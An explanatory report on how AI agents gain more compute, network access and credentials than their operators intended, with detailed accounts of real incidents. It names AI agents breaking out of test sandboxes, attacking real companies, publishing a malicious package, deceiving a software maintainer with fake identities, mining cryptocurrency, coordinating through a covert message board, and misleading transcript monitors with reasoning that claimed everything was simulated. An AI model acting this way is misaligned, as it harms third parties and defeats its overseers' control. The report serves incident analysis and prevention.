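# Accidental and unauthorised growth of an AI system's resources, and the case for caution before deployment

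## What counts as an AI system's resources, and how limits on them fail

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal rather than only answer a question. Whoever runs an agent limits how much computing power it may use, how long it may run, and which networks and accounts it may reach. Those limits sometimes fail, which gives the agent more resources than anyone intended.

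The AI company Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models in practice break-ins against fictional targets. In tests going back to April 2026, some machines that Anthropic and its outside testing partner believed to be offline had a live internet connection. While looking for their targets, the models got into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nobody had decided to give the models internet access, and the models did not have to break out of anything to get it.

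### What an agent acts with

People use the word "agent" loosely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses it for a system that combines a language model with non-AI software to call and run external tools. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adds that an agent carries out plans of several steps with observable side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message. This addition matters most for safety because an agent, unlike a chatbot that gives bad advice, doesn't need a person to act on its output.

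An agent's resources are everything it can act with. The most basic is compute, since nothing runs without it. The compute a trained model uses while working on a task is called inference compute, as distinct from the usually much larger amount used to train it. Engineers often measure inference compute in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Other resources include running time, money, network access, software tools, the number of copies of the agent working in parallel, and credentials, which are passwords, keys or access tokens that prove a right to use a service. Operators often set limits on several of these resources at once by putting the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it.

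Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing about how people might lose control of AI systems, distinguish an agent's affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) from its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). For example, an email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send from it without asking is a permission. An operator can make a mistake with either one even when the other is set correctly.

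### One resource buys another

Capping each of these resources separately is not enough, because one can be converted into another.

More compute helps an agent with almost anything it does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that it lets an agent run more copies, take more reasoning steps and hold more in memory. An agent with money can buy compute, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent earns enough to rent cloud servers and then installs copies of itself on them. An agent has great difficulty opening a bank account because it has no legal identity, so the scheme depends on services that take cryptocurrency. Some already accept it, both for renting servers and for running a model.

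An AI system with network access can find credentials, because people leave them exposed online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that had reached the internet from inside OpenAI's test environment collected 14 publicly exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Credentials can in turn provide more compute, since a system with a key to a cloud account can create a server.

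*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why a spending cap does not reliably limit the resources an agent acquires. Its examples are constructed, but they rely on ordinary cloud computing. In one, an agent may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server. It orders the server at an allowed price and the payment clears, but the provider delivers an administrator credential that works on outside networks. The purchase passed every check because none covered what the purchased item could do. In another example, an agent with permission for one helper signs up under four names and gets four helpers for free, so a spending cap has no effect. In a third, the operator gets a refund, but the credential still works.

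So a budget in dollars or tokens limits how much an agent uses, but not what it can access. To know what an agent can do, the operator has to check which resources it has now, including any it has acquired since it started.

### Intended, enforced and stated limits

"The limit" on an agent can mean three things, and much confusion about incidents comes from failing to distinguish them. The intended limit is how much of a resource the operators meant the system to have. The enforced limit is how much the surrounding software and hardware actually allow. The stated limit is what the operators have told the system, usually in the prompt (the written instructions it gets at the start of a task).

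The danger comes from anything the enforced limit allows but the intended limit does not. An enforced limit that is too tight is a nuisance, but people tend to notice it, because an agent without the access it needs fails at its task and somebody investigates. Too much access causes no such failure, which is probably why loose limits can last so long. The open connection in Anthropic's tests, for example, went unnoticed until late July.

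A stated limit constrains an agent only as far as the agent follows it, so careful wording helps but is no substitute for a technical barrier. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a test of this. Agents restricted only by a prompt made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5 to 68.5 percent. The rates fell to between 4 and 37 percent when the prompt listed the permitted tools one by one, and to zero when software filtered out the forbidden tools before the agents could see them.

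A limit can also fail because it is worded as a fact rather than an instruction. If an agent is told "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, it has no rule to follow and may infer that whatever it has reached is part of the exercise. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the agent finds that it has access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions.

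Ordinary products have these gaps too. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, though set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as requiring no approval. The user meant the agent to ask first, but the enforced limit was closer to "ask me unless the software infers that I would agree". An unsent draft harms nobody, but the settings page would have given a user the wrong idea of what the agent could do.

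The intended, enforced and stated limits all differed in a cyber test run in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains the set-up. Staff switched on internet access so that the agents could download the tools their task required, and that purpose was the intended limit. The enforced limit was the open internet, where an agent could also register accounts, post on public sites and write to strangers. There was hardly any stated limit. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the rest of the internet or not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models already trained to behave well needed such instructions. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent used several invented online identities to press the maintainer of a public software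 project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

A network filter that allowed only the tool downloads would have closed the gap between the enforced limit and the intended one, and the agent could not have reached the maintainer whatever its prompt contained. Filtering by address might not have been enough. If the tools were on the same site where the agent could contact people, the filter would have had to let it read the site but not post there. An explicit instruction would have fixed the stated limit but left the route to the maintainer open. Judging by the tool-call figures above, it would probably have helped, though nobody can say by how much.

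The intended limit is the hardest of the three to repair because it seems never to have been a boundary. AISI's staff had a use in mind for the internet access and did not anticipate others. An operator can check an enforced limit against the intended one only if someone has written the latter down.

### Accident, unauthorised act, and the two together

Enforced limits can diverge from intended ones in two ways. In accidental expansion, a person's mistake increases the system's resources, and the system plays no part. For example, someone types an extra zero into a token cap, giving an agent a million tokens instead of 100,000. In unauthorised expansion, the system increases its own resources without permission. The standard example is OpenAI's agents, which had a narrow channel for installing software packages and exploited flaws in it to reach the whole internet.

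The distinction matters because the two failures need different repairs. An extra zero in a setting would be just as likely with a perfectly well-behaved agent, so it isn't evidence about the model, and the repair is to check settings better. Stix and colleagues make a related point about loss of control in general. They argue that even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, malfunctions would probably still happen occasionally, because nobody can rule them out in advance. When an agent gets past a working limit, however, that is evidence about the agent as well as the limit, and fixing the flaw it used doesn't remove its tendency to look for flaws.

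Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, instead list OpenAI's exploited package channel and Anthropic's misconfigured machines under the same system-level failure, because isolation failed in both. That grouping is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to rebuild, but less useful for deciding whether to trust the model afterwards.

In many real incidents, an operator's mistake accidentally expands an agent's access, and the agent then expands it further. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the accident was a misconfigured connection, which would have remained just a wrong setting if the model had done nothing with it. Instead the model registered accounts, published a malicious software package, collected a security company's credentials when that company's scanner ran the package, and used those credentials to get further in. The model produced this later growth itself, although it had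 talked itself into treating the whole thing as a simulation. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model's training to make it act as its developers intend. By the end of August it was describing operational failure together with two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, which is a better description of an incident with both kinds of cause.

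AISI's incident does not fit neatly into this scheme. The internet access was deliberate, so no setting was wrong in the usual sense, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. But the fake identities were new means of action that nobody had granted. Perhaps the best description is unauthorised expansion within a limit that was already too wide.

### Whether anyone can undo the result

How much an expansion matters depends on what the agent does with it and whether the effects can be undone. Zhai and colleagues sort actions by how far they can be undone, borrowing from database theory. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. An action is reversible if another action exactly cancels it, as deleting a new file cancels creating it. It is compensable if nothing cancels it exactly but something can offset the effect to an acceptable degree, as when a traveller books a ticket and can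 cancel it for a fee. It is irreversible if no remedy exists or none is practical, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs.

The boundaries are less firm than they appear in the definitions. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of its five classes, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Each classification fits some emails, since a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but doesn't undo the disclosure of a patient's medical record to a stranger.

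Waghmare and Sufi also say that an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone has a full record of it, whoever is acting already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

In a sealed sandbox, an operator can easily meet all three conditions by keeping a copy of the starting state and wiping the machine after the test. Once the agent reaches other people's systems, the operator usually has no authority to restore anything there, and outsiders may already have seen the change. The extra actions an agent gains by getting past its limits are therefore, on the whole, the hardest to undo.

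In incidents of this kind, a limit fails, the system uses the extra reach this gives it, and people then find out whether they can undo the result. Lu and Bengio retell a small case, first reported by ABC News in Australia, that follows this sequence. A man asked his personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking software did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it, so the agent could cancel anybody's. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which nobody had asked it to do, and its user moved up to third. He immediately told it to reverse the change, but it had no way to restore the other person's place.

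## Configuration errors that give an AI system too much access or compute

Accidental expansion usually happens because somebody left a setting at its default, mistyped it or never added it. Cloud engineers made these mistakes long before AI agents existed, but the mistakes matter more with an agent. An ordinary program uses only the access its code calls for, whereas an agent stuck on its task may try whatever it can reach.

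### How a setting fails

The simplest error is leaving a connection open. Many machines have internet access unless someone turns it off, and an engineer who forgets to do so gets no error message. As part of a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, so that a forgotten step leaves a machine with too little access instead of too much. But the drive missed the company's evaluations (the tests it runs on its models), especially those in outside partners' environments, where a connection had been left open.

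A connection can also let outsiders in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mistakenly exposed an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests). In May 2026, attackers tried and failed to access internal data through it (METR, 2026).

A valid credential can give more access than its task requires. About thirty actions into a practice break-in, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found credentials, placed within the exercise, that also gave it access to the real internet. Much later in the same run, a security company's automated scanner leaked credentials for the company's live database. It's hard to see why a scanner that opens suspicious software would need access to that database.

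Sharing a credential causes a different problem, because the service can't distinguish between its users. If ten agents use one key, they all share a cap meant for one of them. The log records them all under one name, and the owner can't cut off one agent without cutting off the other nine. The service also can't distinguish a thief's requests from the agents' requests. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for running public AI models and used up a substantial amount of the organisation's credits.

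A quota can fail because nobody set it, because somebody mistyped it, or because it limits the wrong quantity. For example, if an operator caps spending at $100 per run, a system that starts a thousand runs can spend $100,000 without exceeding the cap.

Automatic scaling is a cloud feature that adds servers as demand rises and removes them as it falls. It suits a shop's website, where customers create the demand. An AI agent creates its own demand, for example by splitting a job into more parallel parts, so its ordinary work can trigger scaling. A group of servers that doubles every ten minutes grows from one to 64 in an hour. If nobody has set a maximum, it keeps growing until the money or the provider's supply of servers runs out.

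Retry loops can create duplicate resources. If a program requests a server and the confirmation is lost on the way back, the program treats the request as failed and sends it again. If ten tries all succeed, they produce ten servers, nine of which the program isn't tracking. If each request uses a template, which is a file describing a set of machines to create together, every successful retry duplicates the whole set. Engineers normally prevent this by giving each request a unique label and reusing it on every retry, so that the provider recognises the repeat and creates nothing new. An agent can accidentally bypass this safeguard by writing each attempt from scratch and giving it a new label.

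Something close to this happened in May 2026 on DN42, a network run by hobbyists. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 opened a registration request on DN42's code-hosting site and introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent". Its task was to scan the network. The agent kept deploying the same cloud template on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and its operator shut it down only after 24 hours. The bill came to $6,531.30, according to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). If all the charges fell within that day, the agent spent about $270 an hour. The account comes from the network's side, not the operator's, so it is better evidence of the agent's public actions than of which settings the operator missed.

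That bill is large for one person, but it buys very little compute by the standards of an AI company. There seems to be no public case in which a configuration error gave a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) vastly more compute than its operators intended. Perhaps such errors are rare because providers meter compute and somebody eventually sees the bill. They may also happen inside AI companies, which have little reason to publish them. The detailed evidence about misconfiguration and frontier models concerns network access, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

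### Six runs out of 141,006

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents. It checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents across six runs.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where the model could look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises. The models also ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what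 the models could do unhindered.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked the same real company, which had almost the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions trying and failing to break into its intended target. Then it searched more widely, found the real company's website and attacked that. It downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted an account. Across the four runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

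Mythos 5 was the model in one run. It had read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

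Early on, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, though these were genuine. It also took the year shown on the systems, 2026, as proof of staging.

The package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to check them. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, traced the package through PyPI's public records. It was called mlflow-ui, a name close to that of mlflow, a real package downloaded 778,243 times on the same day, 18 July. According to the records, PyPI quarantined mlflow-ui within 18 minutes, while Anthropic says it was online for just under an hour. PyPI's defences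 did much to limit the damage. The code acted as a criminal's would have. According to its entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, it collected cloud and software-registry credentials and guessed its way into any database it could reach.

The last run involved an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its task as intended until the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours, shut down. The agent kept running. Searching for the target, it scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a real company's application. Later it noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

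Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 suspected its target was real but argued itself out of the suspicion, and the newest model, a research model, stopped. In July Anthropic called this pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. It might still have stopped later, but the original run looks more like luck than reliable restraint.

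### Who noticed, and how late

None of the victims raised the alarm, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected anything. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. It discovered the malicious package six days after the upload, and the earliest incident, which dated from April, after about three months.

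The review also missed an incident from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added it as the fourth. Staff came across it in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, in a set that the first search had not covered. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

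Two configuration errors combined in the January run. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found the open connection, took over a stranger's machine using a password it found in a file, and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

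A working way to quit the task might have prevented this. Anthropic tested this by replaying the research model's run with a command that let it end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up in every replay that started from the point where its target had disappeared. In replays that started later, after the model's output had begun to include doubts about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 percent of the time.

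After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is some evidence that the search worked, though it could have missed kinds of incident that nobody thought to look for.

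The easiest check that would have caught the problem earlier is to try the connection before the test begins. This check has to cover more than the machine on which the model starts, because the research model got out by routing its traffic through its targets, which were online. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could also have watched the logs live, or read more of the transcripts and network records afterwards. Automated review of most evaluations covered only a sample of transcripts, after the evaluations had run. Anthropic said in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

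Outside testers of its unreleased models must now verify that configuration before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. This last check matters for safety because in at least three of the four incidents, the model went outside the test environment after it had failed to reach or crack its assigned target.

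Anthropic also ran several of its monitoring systems over the transcripts of the first three incidents. A new monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The misuse filters on Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have stopped every run within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. When they checked only the models' actions, the filters still flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic leaves these filters off in hacking tests because they flag so much. A third system, which vets each action in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

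The most worrying result was that a monitor reading transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50 percent. The model's repeated assertions that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. Reading an agent's reasoning is often the best way to find out what it is doing, but a sincere-sounding mistake in that reasoning can hide the harm.

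### How common such errors are

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but BTW Media rightly warns against reading this as a failure rate. The runs differed in model, exercise, date and opportunity, and four of the six affected runs hit the same organisation. The review was designed to find incidents, not to measure how often they occur. The fourth incident was found outside those runs, so even the count depended on where Anthropic had looked.

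The single figure also combines how often people leave gaps with how often models do harm once a gap exists. The most useful number on gaps comes from training. Anthropic teaches its models partly by having them attempt tasks in artificial environments and rewarding success. In April 2026 it froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it overhauled them, and it flagged more than 10 percent for faults that ranged from misconfiguration to broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Most of those faults wouldn't have given a model extra access, but the figure suggests that errors are routine where a company builds environments faster than people can check them, as Anthropic says it was doing that spring. A separate scan of its recent internal evaluations found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these led to a break-in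 to outside systems.

Anthropic tested what models do with such a gap in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because another AI system was adjusting the scenario to bring out bad behaviour. The models that did harm also believed, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. But the rates are so far above one in 47,000 that the low overall count is probably due more to how rarely a model had both an open connection and an impossible task than to how well it behaved when it did.

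Other testers have published less. METR said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that a fuller report would follow.

### The dispute over the cause

Some outside security experts blame people. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues that if safety testing depends entirely on the test environment staying secure, the weak point is the environment, not the model. Aviv Nahum of Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion".

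There are good reasons for this view. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It gave the models false information about their situation, and capture-the-flag exercises reward persistence. Anthropic also found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal or hiding what it had done. It took roughly this position in July, when it put the operational failure first.

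That judgement rested on the claim that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The evidence was that their reasoning repeatedly described the systems as simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. By then it had run experiments in which it copied a transcript up to a chosen point, changed something, and let the model continue from there many times.

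Mythos 5 did worst. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies took 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only 1 percent of its actions. It was evidently able to recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

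A second experiment tested whether the belief affected the model's behaviour. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, correcting it should have lowered that rate. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 percent of replays.

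Extra proof that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which already accepted that it was. But a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining contact was just reading. A firm note from the operator cut the share to zero. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it had permission and never checked, which is still reckless, but an operator can address it with a clear instruction.

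In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The experiments partly support this. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Mythos 5 published its package about 1,400 actions into the run, so a rule in the opening prompt might have had much less effect by then. However, the replays began after the model had already gone off course, and a clear boundary from the start might have prevented that.

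Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error. It found no single origin for the biased reasoning, but it found a decision that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found much more usable. At the time, it had weak evidence that the extra training made models lazy. It now calls dropping that training a mistake. A later version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

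Human error and model error are harder to separate than the dispute suggests, because people also made the decisions that shaped the model. The practical difference is that closing the connection protects one environment against every model, while better training still applies when the model is used in environments whose faults nobody has found yet.

Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis, which concerns its own product. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR has an agreement to investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR doesn't appear to have published findings from that investigation yet, and its October review is separate from it. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written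 in August, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

In AISI's test, by comparison, nobody had left the connection open by mistake. Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is strong evidence against the configuration error being the whole cause, because the same model went too far without one. But AISI had not told its agents to stay off the rest of the internet either, so its test doesn't show how Mythos 5 would have behaved if clearly told to.

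## How AI agents enlarge their own resources without permission

Almost any task becomes easier with more computing power, money or access. A second server can help an agent speed up a website or design a bridge. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued on these grounds that capable AI systems would tend to seek resources whatever their goals were, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the idea. It is called instrumental convergence because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. Staying switched on is another such means, since an agent can't finish its task if it has been shut down.

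The argument applies to any agent that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal, even if the agent doesn't enjoy power or have anything like ambition.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Each process has states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The power of a state is, roughly, the reward that an optimal policy could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, so a high-power state is a good starting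 point for many different goals.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one end point, and the right path leads to a room with exits to three others. The agent stays for ever at whichever end point it reaches. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end points, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies on the right. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore goes right in three-quarters of cases. If the left end point is "shut down", most reward functions favour staying on.

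The general theorem applies when one state offers a copy of every option available from another, plus others. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, the state with more options has at least as much power under most reward functions. "Most" means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, at least half of the shuffled versions favour the state with more options. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guarantee to three-quarters in a toy world. It also suggested that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

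These results are about optimal policies, and no trained model is optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and treats learned policies separately. The theorems also give equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function, whereas a developer chooses one on purpose.

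In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that people infer far too much from these theorems. Bostrom's statement combines two claims: that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument that AI threatens humanity needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not about how far an agent would go in pursuing power.

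Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about developers. If most shuffled reward functions favour seeking power, developers need to use some judgement in choosing one, but presumably they do. The agent in the models is also clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent a moral reason not to.

This is persuasive as a reply to arguments for catastrophe, but it has less force against the smaller claim that matters for resource limits. An agent can take a stray credential to finish its task without any plan against humanity, as long as it has no strong enough reason to leave the credential alone. Whether trained models have such a reason depends on their training, and a theorem about shuffled rewards cannot settle that.

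### Training that rewards a way round

A simpler explanation of resource-seeking is the way developers train agents. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in the attempts that scored well. If the model can't do a task with the tools provided, it scores only when it finds another way. Training then strengthens its habit of looking for one.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives examples from the training of the models involved, chiefly an internal research model that the company never intended to release. One agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. After exploring its environment, the agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, gave itself the same rights and changed the time directly. Another agent had to recreate a software library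 without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and, like the first agent, earned a reward.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure every problem has an intended solution. It later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as the run went on.

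Training and instrumental convergence could both contribute to this behaviour, because training can teach a model how useful access is. But the two explanations imply different patterns. If agents seek resources because resources help with almost any goal, they should do so on easy tasks as well as hard ones, whereas a learned habit of looking for a way round obstacles should appear mainly when something blocks them. A developer can weaken a learned habit by removing broken tasks from training and rewarding models for giving up on impossible ones, but that would do less about an incentive that comes with having goals at all.

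### Cryptocurrency mining during training

Rewards for persistence do not easily explain the ROME case. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced the open-source agent model ROME, reports that during the model's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources, as well as traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing heavy calculations.

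The team first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a wrong network setting or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself.

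In one episode, the agent opened a tunnel from a cloud server to an outside address, which can give an outsider remote access to the server. It also diverted graphics processors from the team's training work to cryptocurrency mining. The agent did both without being prompted, and its task required neither. *Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning.

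Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect an agent to acquire money and an outside connection, but the paper doesn't identify a goal that these would serve. It gives no figures for the processors, hours or money involved, and quotes none of the agent's reasoning. It also doesn't test whether the agent was imitating something in its training data. Intruders often install mining software on servers they have broken into, and a model that has read many accounts of this might do the same while trying things out. The case is good evidence that an agent can misuse its developer's compute during training, long before release, but we can't infer much from it about why the agent did so.

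### Missed chances at OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI's incident, which developed over about ten weeks, is much better documented. The agents had no direct internet connection in the tasks that triggered it. They got software packages from Artifactory, a package store inside the company's research network, and many agents shared a credential for it. On 8 May, during training, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. According to OpenAI, it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file behind.

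Four days later an agent that needed a missing data file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. From 13 May other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the package store as a message board. The shared credential already allowed them to leave files there, so they didn't have to break into anything.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access. This was the earliest known chance to stop the agents, but they went on using both in June. The delay gave them extra time. It also meant that both were available while the research model behind most of the later attack was in training, so the model had the opportunity to learn that such methods worked.

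On 26 June, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, agents used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory, and then created accounts of their own. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

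The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the unauthorised administrator-level access and took the service offline. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the vulnerable routes it had found. These changes repaired the package store, but agents could still find other ways to communicate through it. Incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, even though responders had seen it on 27 June.

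Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs in the records behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) began at about nine that evening. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight.

Their access then grew quickly. On 8 July they set up a new message board. On 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Agents also took over a cloud machine that a stranger was renting that day, which gave them a more convenient route to the internet. On 10 July an agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. On 11 July agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose production credentials and, later that day, to run the agents' commands. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had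 run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

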